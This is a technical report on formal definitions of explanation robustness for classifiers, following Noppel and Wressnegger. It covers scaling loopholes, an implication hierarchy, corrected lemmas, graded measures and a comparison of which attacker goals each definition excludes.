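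The three constraints treat sudden changes in the explanation differently. The earlier example, s(x) = min(x, 1), has gradient 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. Around x = 0.9, the explanation is constant as long as δ is below 0.1, so the system satisfies Loc|ExplEq there. With δ = 0.2, the attacker can cross the kink at x = 1 and change the explanation by 1. The system then satisfies Loc|ExplSim only if ε is at least 1, and Loc|Lip only if K is at least 10, because the explanation changes by 1 over a distance barely greater than 0.1. At x = 0.99, K must be at least 100. The required K grows without limit as x approaches the kink, so no single K works for every pair of inputs.

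ReLU networks have many such kinks. ExplSim allows jumps of limited size, whereas Lip allows none when it applies to all pairs. ExplEq is useful mainly for certificates, which can rely on the gradient being constant within each linear piece of the network.

Noppel and Wressnegger count δ, ε, K and the distance measures as parts of the definition. Loc|ExplSim with δ = 4/255 is therefore a different definition from Loc|ExplSim with δ = 8/255, and readers cannot check a claim that a system is "robust" without knowing the values used.

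They also distinguish robustness around x from general robustness, in which x ranges over all inputs as well:

for every x and every x̃: R(x, x̃) implies C(x, x̃)

An evaluation on 1,000 test images measures robustness around each of those images. The clinic will use the classifier on photographs that nobody has tested, so it wants something closer to general robustness. But general robustness also covers inputs that no camera would produce, such as random noise, so a system can fail it because of pairs that do not matter to the clinic.

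### The free scaling factor

Two heatmaps with the scores (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) look the same once software stretches each to the full colour range. Noppel and Wressnegger include a scaling factor γ in the constraints so that only relative differences between scores count. The definition requires only that some positive γ satisfies the constraints, and γ can differ for each pair of heatmaps.

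This freedom creates a loophole. When the distance comes from a norm,

‖h(x) − γ·h(x̃)‖ ≤ ‖h(x)‖ + γ·‖h(x̃)‖

As γ approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches ‖h(x)‖. If ‖h(x)‖ is smaller than ε, a small enough γ satisfies ExplSim for any h(x̃), so the attacker can replace the explanation with anything and the system still meets the definition.

The two-feature classifier is an example of this gap at ε = 1.5. Its explanation is (1, c), with c between −1 and 1, so its norm is at most about 1.41 and every pair of inputs satisfies ExplSim. This includes the pair with explanations (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart and would fail ExplSim without the factor.

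When ε is smaller than ‖h(x)‖ and the distance is Euclidean, the factor turns the constraint into a limit on the angle between the two explanations, which may be at most

arcsin(ε / ‖h(x)‖)

For an explanation of norm 1, ε = 0.5 allows an angle of up to 30 degrees. This is a sensible requirement, but the same ε is stricter for explanations with a larger norm. The constraint also depends on which explanation is rescaled. The distance from h(x) = (1, 0) to the nearest multiple of (1, 1) is 0.71, but the distance from h(x) = (1, 1) to the nearest multiple of (1, 0) is 1. General robustness covers rescaling either explanation, while robustness around x covers only rescaling the one compared with h(x).

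The factor affects the other two constraints less. Lip holds automatically for any pair farther apart than ‖h(x)‖/K, but it still restricts closer pairs. The factor cannot make ExplEq hold trivially, because γ must be positive and positive scaling never makes two explanations that point in different directions equal. The factor also has no effect on distances that ignore positive scaling, such as cosine distance, Pearson correlation and the rank-based measures.

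Noppel notes in his thesis that the factor γ is not strictly necessary, because explanations usually run from 0 to 1 and display libraries often rescale them automatically. Rescaling closes the loophole only if the definition also drops γ. A definition that keeps γ needs an ε below the smallest norm that occurs. An explanation that runs from 0 to 1 gives some feature a score of 1, so its Euclidean norm is at least 1 and any ε below 1 is safe. Under mean squared error, the threshold can be far lower. A 1,024-pixel heatmap with one pixel at 1 and the rest at 0 is only about 0.001 from an all-zero heatmap.

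Rescaling an explanation's scores to run from 0 to 1 changes what the definition measures, because it subtracts the lowest score before dividing by the range. The scores (0.50, 0.51, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.50) are almost identical, but after rescaling they become (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). A system with nearly flat explanations can look very fragile for this reason alone. Dividing each explanation by its norm avoids this, although it fails for an explanation that is zero everywhere.

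### The two-feature classifier under each definition

With γ = 1, Euclidean distances, and the gradient of g as the explanation for both classes, the two-feature classifier's explanation changes only through cos(100·x₂), whose slope is at most 100. Therefore, K = 100 is the smallest K for which the system satisfies Lip for every pair of inputs.

The table gives the smallest ε and K for which the system satisfies Loc|ExplSim and Loc|Lip. Two columns are for the single input x = (0.5, 0), and the other two are for all pairs.

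| δ | ε around x | K around x | ε in general | K in general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 46 | 0.96 | 100 |
| 0.032 | 2 | 72 | 2 | 100 |

In the last row, the system is Lipschitz continuous, yet the explanation moves by 2, the greatest distance possible between two of its explanations. This can happen because K limits only the rate of change. Over a distance of 0.032, which is close to the 8/255 radius common for images, K = 100 allows a change of up to 3.2, so it gives no protection here. To keep the explanation within 0.1 of the original at that radius, K would have to be about 3.

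At δ = 0.001, robustness around x looks much better than general robustness, because ε is 0.005 around x and 0.10 in general. The input (0.5, 0) is at a peak of the cosine, where the explanation changes slowly, while an input a quarter of a cycle away, at x₂ = 0.0157, is where it changes fastest. A test set with inputs only at the peaks would understate the general ε by a factor of 20.

Adding ClsEq changes nothing around (0.5, 0), since every input within 0.032 has the same class. It doesn't help in general either, because the attacker can reverse the second score without leaving the class. The system fails ExplEq for every positive δ, since any change in x₂ away from the peak changes the explanation. It would pass if the attacker could change only x₁.

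The explanation-preserving attack from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0) changes the class but leaves the explanation at (1, 1), so this pair perfectly satisfies all three constraints, none of which requires the prediction to be correct.

### Who uses which definition

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) defines "attribution robustness" as Lipschitz continuity of the explanation, either within δ of x or globally. Noppel and Wressnegger note that Ivankay and colleagues (2021, 2022) and Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2021) use the same term for Loc+ClsEq|ExplSim around x, which sets a fixed limit on how much the explanation may change and covers only pairs of inputs with the same class. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) use Loc|ExplSim around x without naming it.

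| Work | Restriction | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Loc | Lip |
| Wang and colleagues | Loc, or none | Lip |
| Ivankay and colleagues | Loc+ClsEq | ExplSim |
| Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian | Loc+ClsEq | ExplSim |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Loc+ClsEq | ExplSim |
| Levine, Singla and Feizi | Loc | ExplSim |
| Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2022) | Loc | ExplSim |

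The table follows Noppel and Wressnegger's classification. The only approach they place under Loc|ExplEq calculates how far an input can move before it leaves its linear piece of a ReLU network. Several of the nine definitions they consider relevant, such as ClsEq|Lip, are not used by any approach in their survey.

Two papers could correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the same system has attributional robustness, because they use the name for different properties. One example is the version of the two-feature classifier that explains the score of the predicted class, so that the explanation jumps at the boundary. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this classifier satisfies Loc+ClsEq|ExplSim as a general requirement, because explanations within a class differ by at most 0.96 at distance δ. It fails Loc|Lip for every K because of the jump.

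Wang and colleagues want to stop attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction. ClsEq would be enough for that, but their definition omits it and is therefore stricter than their attack requires. Their theorems avoid the jump at the class boundary by explaining the same score, such as the score for "dog", on both sides. In a deployed system that always explains its current prediction, the explanation can still jump there.

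Their definition also differs from what they measured. They define robustness with Euclidean distances, but their experiments limit the attacker by the L∞ norm, to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps per value. On the small colour image considered earlier, 8 steps per value can add up to a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a Lipschitz constant K would allow the explanation to move by up to 1.74·K. For the attacked images, they report top-k overlap, rank correlation, cosine distance, and how far the heatmap's centre of mass moves, but not K. These results are evidence about whether explanations stay similar under a particular attack, which is closer to ExplSim than to the Lipschitz condition.

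Definitions also differ in how they measure the distance between explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger list many works that favour comparing explanations only by how they rank features, including those of Ghorbani et al., Levine et al. and Carbone et al. A top-k requirement can be written as ExplSim if the distance is one minus the fraction of top-k features that the two explanations share. If at least 80 of the top 100 features must stay in the top 100, then ε is 0.2. An ε of 0 would require the same top 100 features, but the explanations could still differ in those features' scores and order.

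### Graded measures of robustness

A system either meets each of these definitions or fails it. A developer comparing two defences usually needs to know which system is better, even when both fail. The simplest remedy is to report the smallest ε or K with which a system passes, as in the table for the two-feature classifier. Chen and colleagues list two measures, max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity, which, judging by their names, report the largest and the average change in the explanation near x. The largest change equals the smallest ε that satisfies Loc|ExplSim around x.

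In an appendix to his thesis, Noppel suggests three kinds of graded measure. One is the share of pairs that satisfy the constraint. Another is how close pairs come to satisfying it, on average or in the worst case. The third weights either measure by how likely one of the two inputs is to occur. He gives no formulas, but for ExplSim around x the first two options amount to

share = P[ d(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ ε ]

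average = E[ d(h(x), h(x̃)) ]

worst case = max d(h(x), h(x̃))

where x̃ is drawn from, or ranges over, the permitted inputs.

If we set ε = 1 for the two-feature classifier at (0.5, 0) and draw x₂ at random within half a cycle on either side, between −0.0314 and 0.0314, half of the draws satisfy the constraint. The average change is 1, and the worst is 2. Only the worst case describes what a competent attacker can achieve, because the attacker chooses x̃ and has no reason to choose it at random. The gap between random and chosen perturbations can be much wider in many dimensions.

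The same reasoning applies to the weights. Weighting by the probability of x makes sense because a clinic cares more about the kinds of photograph it sees every day. Weighting by the probability of x̃ would discount the inputs an attacker constructs, because these almost never occur naturally.

Chen and colleagues use an average over worst cases. They take a victim image x and a target image z, search for the perturbation v within the attacker's limit that brings the explanation of x closest to that of z, and average the remaining distance:

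E₍ₓ,𝓏₎ [ ‖h(x + v) − h(z)‖² ]

A higher value means that attacks end farther from their targets. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so the researchers grouped images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, into ten clusters and chose 15 from each. These 150 images give 22,350 ordered pairs.

This measure applies only to targeted attacks. An attack that ruins the original explanation without reproducing the target counts as a failure for the attacker here, but as a failure of the system under ExplSim.

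The measure also depends on how far apart the explanations were before the attack. Chen and colleagues applied it to models trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. A weight α sets the strength of the penalty. They recorded the distance to the target after a small random perturbation at the start of the attack, and again at the end.

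| α | Start (×10⁻⁷) | End (×10⁻⁷) | Reduction (×10⁻⁷) | End as share of start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 17.3 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 63% |
| 10 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 62% |

The model with α = 10 is almost twice as robust as the one with α = 0 when robustness is measured by the final distance between explanations. But its explanations were already much farther apart at the start, and the attack reduced the distance by more in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the better classification robustness improved explanation robustness. The attack reduced the distance by nearly the same proportion on all three models. The ranking depends on which measure of robustness is used, so a comparison of defences should report the starting distance as well as the final one.

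Wang and colleagues also evaluate robustness over a range of radii, averaging a similarity score over all test images at each of four values of δ. They plot these averages against the logarithm of δ, so that each doubling counts equally, and report the area under the curve. This gives one number per method and avoids having to choose a single δ, but a method that does well at 2 steps and fails at 16 can get the same score as one that is mediocre throughout. For a user who knows how large a radius an attacker can use, the curve near that radius is more useful than the area.

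Probability also enters when the model itself is random. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, whom Noppel and Wressnegger cite for finer-grained measures, study Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. Even for a fixed x and a fixed x̃, one can ask how probable it is that a network drawn from this distribution keeps its explanation within ε. Levine, Singla and Feizi instead estimate the explanation from randomly perturbed copies of the input. The probability in their guarantee is about whether this sampling produces a misleading estimate, so a 99% guarantee does not mean that 99% of attacks fail.

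## Which definitions imply which

A system that satisfies one of the twelve definitions often satisfies others. Most of these implications follow from two rules. A definition gets weaker when it covers fewer pairs of inputs, so adding Loc or ClsEq never makes it harder to satisfy. It also gets weaker when it requires less of each pair. For example, equal explanations are at distance 0, so ExplEq implies both ExplSim and Lip for any ε and K.

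Noppel combines these rules into a hierarchy and reports that he also checked its completeness with a program. The table lists the definitions from strictest to weakest, assuming the same δ, ε, K and distance measures throughout. Each definition implies those in the last column of its row, and everything they imply in turn.

| No. | Restriction | Constraint | In words | Directly implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
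| 1 | none | ExplEq | every explanation is equal (too strict) | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | Loc | ExplEq | nearby inputs have equal explanations | 6, 9, 10 |
| 3 | ClsEq | ExplEq | one explanation per class (too strict) | 7, 8, 10 |
| 4 | none | ExplSim | every explanation is similar (too strict) | 7, 9 |
| 5 | none | Lip | the explanation moves at most K times as far as the input | 6, 8 |
| 6 | Loc | Lip | the same limit, for nearby inputs | 11; also 9 if ε ≥ Kδ |
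| 7 | ClsEq | ExplSim | explanations are similar within each class | 12 |
| 8 | ClsEq | Lip | the limit K applies within each class | 11 |
| 9 | Loc | ExplSim | nearby inputs have similar explanations | 12 |
| 10 | Loc+ClsEq | ExplEq | nearby inputs of one class have equal explanations | 11, 12 |
| 11 | Loc+ClsEq | Lip | the limit K applies to nearby inputs of one class | 12 if ε ≥ Kδ |
| 12 | Loc+ClsEq | ExplSim | nearby inputs of one class have similar explanations | – |

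Without further assumptions, no definition implies one above it. For general robustness on suitable input spaces, however, Loc|ExplEq implies ExplEq, and Loc|Lip implies Lip.

### Definitions that are too strict

A linear classifier with two classes shows why equal explanations are of little use. Its scores are w·x for one class and −w·x for the other, so the gradient of the predicted class's score is w for every input in the first class and −w for every input in the second. Each class therefore has one explanation, as ClsEq|ExplEq requires. If the system explained the first class's score for every input, every explanation would be w, which satisfies ExplEq. These explanations describe the model correctly, but a dermatologist would see the same heatmap on every photograph labelled benign, wherever the lesion was.

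Unrestricted ExplSim is only slightly weaker when it is required around one input x instead of for all pairs. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that any two explanations must still lie within 2ε of each other.

When required of every input, Loc|ExplEq is as strict as ExplEq on most input spaces, although Noppel and Wressnegger do not label it too strict. If an unbroken path connects any two inputs, as in the space of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, we can place inputs along the path so that each is within δ of the next. Neighbouring inputs must have equal explanations, so the first and last must too. The system therefore has only one explanation, however small δ is. The definition remains useful around a single x, because the explanation only has to stay constant within δ of x.

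### Extending a Lipschitz bound by short steps

A similar argument works for Lipschitz bounds. Suppose the system satisfies Loc|Lip for every pair of inputs within δ of each other, with γ = 1. Take two inputs x and x̃ at a larger distance D. On a convex space, every point on the straight line between them is also an input. Divide this line into n equal steps, with n large enough that D/n ≤ δ. Each step changes the explanation by at most K·D/n, so by the triangle inequality the total change is at most

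n · K · D/n = K · D

This is the Lipschitz condition for x and x̃, so the system satisfies Lip everywhere with the same K. For example, with K = 100 and δ = 0.01, four steps of 0.008 connect two inputs that are 0.032 apart. Each step changes the explanation by at most 0.8, so the total change is at most 3.2, which equals the Lipschitz bound of 100 × 0.032.

A developer who proves K = 100 for every pair within 0.0001 has therefore proved it for every pair. The radius matters only when the definition concerns a single x, because then the steps after the first start from inputs the definition does not cover. Wang and colleagues are discussing this single-input version when they warn that the gradient of a ReLU network usually keeps its direction only in a neighbourhood too small for most practical purposes. For the earlier two-feature classifier, the K required around (0.5, 0) rose from 46 at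 δ = 0.01 to 72 at δ = 0.032.

The result also depends on what "convex" means. Noppel and Wressnegger's proof uses a point halfway between the two inputs. Noppel's thesis requires only that between any two inputs there is a third whose distances to them add up to the distance between them. This weaker condition does not guarantee the result. Let the inputs be all numbers from 0 up to but not including 0.3, and all numbers above 0.7 up to 1. Between any two of them lies a third, but inputs on opposite sides of the gap are more than 0.4 apart. With δ = 0.3, an explanation that is constant on each side therefore satisfies Loc|Lip for every K, even if the two sides have completely different explanations. The space of images with pixel values between 0 and 1 has no such gaps.

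Noppel and Wressnegger warn that their two results about chains may fail for discrete features, which leave gaps between possible inputs. For example, an Android app either requests a permission or doesn't. If a malware detector encodes these features as zeros and ones, any two different inputs are at least 1 apart. With δ = 0.5, Loc covers no pair of different inputs, so the detector satisfies Loc|Lip no matter how much its explanations vary.

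### The free scaling factor breaks the chain

Noppel and Wressnegger state the lemma for constraints with a free scaling factor γ. Their proof takes two steps, from x₁ to x₂ and from x₂ to x₃, over distances d₁₂ and d₂₃:

‖h(x₁) − γ₁·h(x₂)‖ ≤ K·d₁₂  and  ‖h(x₂) − γ₂·h(x₃)‖ ≤ K·d₂₃

It then adds the two inequalities. But the first one ends at γ₁·h(x₂), and the second starts at h(x₂). To join them, we have to multiply the second by γ₁, which gives

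‖h(x₁) − γ₁γ₂·h(x₃)‖ ≤ K·(d₁₂ + γ₁·d₂₃)

If γ₁ is greater than 1, this limit is larger than the one the lemma claims.

The gap is not only in the proof, because the lemma is false in this form. Consider an explanation that depends only on the first feature, x₁, which runs from 0 to 0.02:

| First feature x₁ | Explanation h |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | (10, 0) |
| above 0 and up to 0.01 | (1, 0) |
| from 0.01 to 0.02 | (cos t, sin t), with t = 100·(x₁ − 0.01) |

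Let K = 100 and δ = 0.01. Rescaling (10, 0) to (1, 0) carries no penalty, and the explanation then rotates slowly enough that every pair within δ satisfies the constraint. Between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.02, Lip allows a distance of 100 × 0.02 = 2. But the explanation at 0.02 is about (0.54, 0.84), and every positive multiple of it is at least 8.4 away from (10, 0), so this pair violates Lip.

Setting γ = 1 repairs the proof. Noppel's thesis points towards this repair by noting that γ is unnecessary for explanations that already run from 0 to 1, but it keeps γ in the definition and the proof, so its lemma has the same fault. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 does not help if γ stays free, because the rescaled explanations still differ in norm and γ₁ can still exceed 1. Scaling every explanation to Euclidean norm 1 helps because the constraint then depends only on the angle between explanations.

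The observation about 2ε also holds only when γ = 1, for the same reason. The chain of equal explanations holds for any positive γ, because if h(x₁) = γ₁·h(x₂) and h(x₂) = γ₂·h(x₃), then h(x₁) = γ₁γ₂·h(x₃), which is still a positive multiple of h(x₃). We assume γ = 1 from here on.

### From a rate of change to a distance

A Lipschitz bound also limits how far the explanation can move within a given radius. If two inputs are at most δ apart, their explanations differ by at most K times that distance, which is at most Kδ. Therefore

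Loc|Lip implies Loc|ExplSim for every ε ≥ Kδ

With K = 100 and δ = 0.01, Kδ is 1, so the system satisfies Loc|ExplSim with ε = 1. The two-feature classifier's explanation changes by up to 0.96 at that radius, which is close to this limit. The argument applies to each pair separately, without a chain, so it also holds around a single x, for pairs of the same class, and with a free γ.

Noppel and Wressnegger reverse the inequality in their statement of this lemma, printing ε ≤ Kδ instead of ε ≥ Kδ. With K = 100 and δ = 0.01, the misprinted lemma would guarantee ε = 0.5, which the two-feature classifier violates, and even ε = 0, which would make all nearby explanations equal. Their proof and diagram have the correct direction. Noppel's thesis corrects the statement in the main text, but its appendix has a new misprint in the version for pairs of the same class. It gives the condition as δ ≥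 Kδ, with the input limit on both sides, so the condition would depend only on K. The appendix's proof is correct.

The converse is false. The earlier example s(x) = min(x, 1), whose gradient jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1, satisfies Loc|ExplSim with ε = 1 but fails Loc|Lip for every K.

An explanation without jumps can still lack Lipschitz stability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of properties of attribution methods, lists Lipschitz stability as strictly stronger than continuity. For instance, if the explanation is the gradient, the score s(x) = ⅔·x^(3/2) has the explanation √x, which is continuous for all x ≥ 0. When the input moves from 0 to x̃, the explanation moves 1/√x̃ times as far. This ratio is 100 at x̃ = 0.0001 and grows without limit as x̃ approaches 0, so no Lipschitz constant K is large enough. A tester who has measured only small changes in the explanation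 at one radius therefore cannot infer a Lipschitz constant.

### Distance limits add up

Short steps also connect distant inputs under Loc|ExplSim, but each step lets the explanation move by another ε. If the system satisfies the definition for every pair within δ, the explanation can move by at most nε between inputs connected by n steps, at distance nδ. For the two-feature classifier, ε = 0.10 is enough for all pairs within 0.001. Ten steps give a limit of 1.0 at distance 0.01, where the true maximum is 0.96. At distance 0.0314, the explanation can move by 2, so the system satisfies Loc|ExplSim with ε = 0.10 but fails unrestricted ExplSim with the same ε.

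A developer who has tested a system at δ = 2/255 therefore cannot report the same ε for an attacker who may use 8/255. If the result at 2/255 held for every pair of inputs, 4ε would be a safe limit at 8/255. If it held only around the tested images, it would give no limit beyond 2/255.

### Gaps and bends in a class

With ClsEq, a chain must stay within one class, and a class can consist of separate regions. Suppose a classifier labels lesions malignant when the first feature is below 0.3 or above 0.7, and benign in between. Its explanation is (1, 0) in the lower malignant region, (0, 1) in the upper one, and constant in the benign region. With δ = 0.3, nearby inputs of the same class always have equal explanations, so the system satisfies Loc+ClsEq|ExplEq. But the malignant class has two explanations, so the system fails ClsEq|ExplEq. The system also satisfies Loc+ClsEq|Lip with K = 1, while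 ClsEq|Lip requires a K of about 3.5.

Such a classifier may be working properly, since a lesion can look malignant for more than one reason. But tests on one kind of malignant lesion show nothing about the classifier's explanations for another kind, even though the label is the same.

A region can also be connected but bent. Explanations that are equal locally are then equal throughout the region, but a local Lipschitz bound may not hold throughout it. For example, the two ends of a horseshoe-shaped region may be 0.02 apart while the path between them inside the region has length 1. With K = 1 and δ = 0.01, the local condition lets the explanation change by up to about 1 from one end to the other, while ClsEq|Lip with the same K allows a change of only 0.02.

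Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect for surfaces on which the network's output is constant. They bound the change in the explanation between two images by the length of the shortest path along the surface. This path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images can have drastically different explanations.

Some published measures combine nearness, class and rate of change. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes Relative Input Stability, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed for feature attributions. This measure divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input and takes the largest ratio over neighbours with the same predicted class. The result is close to Loc+ClsEq|Lip around x. A good score for one image does not cover its neighbours in other classes or distant images in its own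 class.

### From tested inputs to all inputs

Tests cover only a sample of inputs. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025), for example, defines a local Lipschitz estimate for each test input. Even if a search found the exact maximum for each input, the results would apply only to those inputs and their neighbourhoods.

A result for a tested photograph extends, in weaker form, to any new photograph close enough to it. Suppose the system satisfies Loc|ExplSim around a tested image x, and a new photograph z is at distance r from x, with r less than δ. Every input within δ − r of z is also within δ of x, so the explanations of that input and of z are both within ε of h(x), and therefore within 2ε of each other. With δ = 8/255 and r = 3/255, the result holds around z with radius 5/255 and limit 2ε. But a photograph of a different lesion will almost certainly differ from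 every tested photograph by more than 8 brightness steps in some pixel, so the argument does not apply to it.

A random sample can still support a statistical claim. If 1,000 randomly drawn photographs all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of photographs from the same source would fail the test. This bound applies to actual robustness only if the test finds every violation and the attacker cannot choose which photograph to start from.

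Testing every input and finding a suitable radius around each would not always be enough either, because general robustness needs one δ for all inputs and the individual radii may shrink towards zero. For example, let x₁ run from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 1. A classifier predicts class B in the wedge |x₂| ≤ x₁/10 and class A above and below it. Its explanation is (1, 0) above the wedge, (0, 1) below it, and constant inside.

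Under Loc+ClsEq|ExplSim with ε = 1, every input has some positive radius that works, but no single positive δ works for all of them. The two explanations for class A are about 1.41 apart, which is more than ε, so the radius around an A input must not reach across the wedge. At x₁ = 0.5 the wedge is 0.1 wide, and δ = 0.09 works for every input there. At x₁ = 0.05 it is 0.01 wide, and the width falls to zero at the tip. A tester who sampled only inputs near x₁ = 0.5 would report δ = 0.09 and miss that it fails closer to the tip.

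The theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues requires the part of the surface inside the ball around x to be connected. A radius that works for one input may not work for another. Noppel argues that in some cases only a radius of δ = 0 would work for every input, and that related work has overlooked this. However, the theorem claims a bound only around a single input.

Without ClsEq, a weaker result still holds if the inputs form a closed and bounded set, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. If every input has some positive radius within which explanations stay within ε of its own, then one radius δ works for every input, with 2ε in place of ε. To prove this, draw a ball around each input with half its radius. Finitely many of these balls cover the whole set. Let δ be the smallest half-radius among them. Any two inputs within δ of each other lie within the full radius of the same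 centre, so their explanations differ by at most 2ε.

A common δ therefore exists for 2ε, although it may be far too small to matter against a real attacker. The argument fails for the wedge because the tip belongs to class B. With ClsEq, the ball around the tip limits only the explanations of other B inputs, but the pairs that break the argument are A inputs on either side of the tip.

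## Why a stable explanation does not stop every attacker

A stricter definition in the hierarchy allows fewer changes to the explanation, but it does not always stop more attackers. An attacker who wants the heatmap to stay unchanged benefits from any rule that preserves it. Noppel and Wressnegger point out this conflict but leave its extent open.

### How the definitions conflict

Suppose the clinic's developer expects only a competitor who moves heatmaps onto bare skin but leaves the labels correct. That attack is prediction-preserving, so Loc+ClsEq|ExplSim covers every pair of inputs the competitor can use. To cover dual attacks, which also change the class, the developer has to drop ClsEq and aim for Loc|ExplSim.

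Loc|ExplSim requires a similar explanation for every nearby input, including those the classifier gets wrong. An attacker can therefore use ordinary PGD to flip "malignant" to "benign" and ignore the heatmap, because the defence keeps it on the lesion. Noppel and Wressnegger write that implementing any of their definitions helps an attacker who wants to preserve the explanation. This is true except for the definitions with ClsEq, which let the explanation change once the label has changed.

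They then consider the opposite requirement, under which the explanation must move by more than a threshold whenever the class changes. With ε as the threshold, it reads

if d(x, x̃) ≤ δ and F(x) ≠ F(x̃), then d(h(x), h(x̃)) > ε

Requiring the explanation to change whenever the label flips rules out attacks that flip the label but preserve the explanation. But an untargeted dual attacker, who wants a wrong label and any different heatmap, then only has to flip the label, because the heatmap changes with it.

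This may be the smaller danger when a person reads the heatmap. Vadillo and colleagues considered an attack hardest to hide when the heatmap fits neither the true nor the predicted class. However, the requirement sets only how far the heatmap moves, not where, so the heatmap may still highlight something that seems to support the false label.

The table shows which attacker goals each requirement rules out around an input x. An attack preserves the explanation if it changes the explanation by at most ε, and alters it if the change is larger. The rows for similar explanations also cover the Lipschitz definitions when Kδ ≤ ε.

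| Requirement | Prediction-only | Explanation-preserving | Prediction-preserving | Dual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar explanations within a class (definitions with ClsEq) | possible | possible | excluded | possible |
| Similar explanations for all nearby inputs (definitions without ClsEq) | possible | possible | excluded | excluded |
| Change on flip | possible | excluded | possible | possible |
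| Similar explanations within a class, and change on flip | possible | excluded | excluded | possible |
| Same class for all nearby inputs | excluded | excluded | possible | excluded |
| Same class for all nearby inputs, and similar explanations | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |

### A joint requirement

The last row of the table combines ordinary robustness of the prediction with robustness of the explanation. The argument for it is this report's own and does not come from Noppel and Wressnegger. An XAI-system meets the joint requirement around x if

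for every x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ δ: F(x̃) = F(x) and d(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ ε

Prediction-only, explanation-preserving and dual attacks must all change the predicted class, which the first half rules out. A prediction-preserving attack must move the explanation by more than ε, which the second half rules out. A targeted attacker can still move the explanation closer to the target t, but by the triangle inequality it stays at least d(h(x), t) − ε away.

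The joint requirement is equivalent to requiring both Loc|ExplSim and change on flip. If some x̃ within δ of x had another class, Loc|ExplSim would require its explanation to be within ε of h(x), while change on flip would require it to be more than ε away. No such x̃ can therefore exist when both definitions hold, so they contradict each other only at inputs from which an attacker can reach another class.

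Neither half of the joint requirement implies the other. In the two-feature classifier, no input within a radius of 0.35 of (0.5, 0) has the other class, yet the second score of the gradient reverses within 0.032. A developer who had proved the prediction robust there would still not know whether the explanation was stable. The system meets the joint requirement around (0.5, 0) with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.46. Around (0.01, 0), it fails at the same δ for every ε, because lowering x₁ by 0.01 brings the input to the decision boundary, and a slight decrease in x₂ then takes it across.

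When x is near the decision boundary, no choice of explanation method h can rule out an attack. Suppose the attacker can reach an x̃ within δ of x that the classifier assigns to another class. If h(x̃) is within ε of h(x), the attacker has an explanation-preserving attack; otherwise, they have a dual attack, which changes both the prediction and the explanation. A better h can determine which of the two is possible at x̃, but only a change to the classifier can remove both.

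If the inputs form a connected space, no useful classifier can keep the class constant within δ of every input. Any two inputs can be linked by a chain of steps shorter than δ, so if the class never changed within δ, every input would get the same class. A useful classifier therefore has a boundary between classes, and close to it the requirement that both the prediction and the explanation stay stable fails.

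A developer could let the system refuse to classify inputs that are less than δ from the boundary, and refer them to a doctor. If an attacker alters a photograph on the malignant side by at most δ, part of that distance is used to reach the boundary, so the altered photograph ends up less than δ inside the benign region and the system refers it. The attacker can cause extra referrals but cannot make the system classify the photograph as benign. This defence works only if the system has a reliable lower bound on the distance to the boundary, which a failed PGD attack does not provide. It also leaves the doctor without a usable prediction on what may be the hardest photographs.

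### Comparing the explanations of two classes

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanation-preserving attacks look easy only because researchers compared heatmaps for a single class. An attack that changes the prediction from "monkey" to "fish" tends to weaken the heatmap for "monkey" and strengthen the one for "fish", so the paper compares both.

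Let y be the original class and y′ the new one, and let h_y(x) be the explanation of the score s_y(x). Their measure is

D(x, x̃) = ½ ( ‖h_y(x) − h_y(x̃)‖₁ + ‖h_y′(x) − h_y′(x̃)‖₁ )

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all features. If the attack succeeds, then

D(x, x̃) ≥ ½ ( s_y(x) − s_y′(x) )

The proof assumes completeness, which means that the relevance scores for a class add up to that class's score. Integrated Gradients has this property up to a constant that cancels here. The sum of the differences between two heatmaps cannot exceed the sum of their absolute differences, so a class's score changes by at most the L1 change in its heatmap. To succeed, the attacker must lower s_y, raise s_y′, or both, until s_y′ reaches s_y. The two score changes must add up to at least the original margin between the scores, so the L1 changes in the two heatmaps must as well.

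The bound does not depend on δ, so a larger budget does not help the attacker get below it. Boopathy and colleagues searched for attacks that flip the class with as little change in D as possible. The bound was fairly tight on small networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the median discrepancy was 9.82 and the median bound was 8.11. On CIFAR-10, they were 4.36 and 3.54.

However, the bound shrinks with the margin and reaches zero at the decision boundary. In the lowest tenth of CIFAR-10 images, the discrepancy was at most 0.86, a fifth of the median. For the two-feature classifier, using Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) and class scores g and −g, the bound falls from 0.5 at (0.5, 0) to 0.01 at (0.01, 0).

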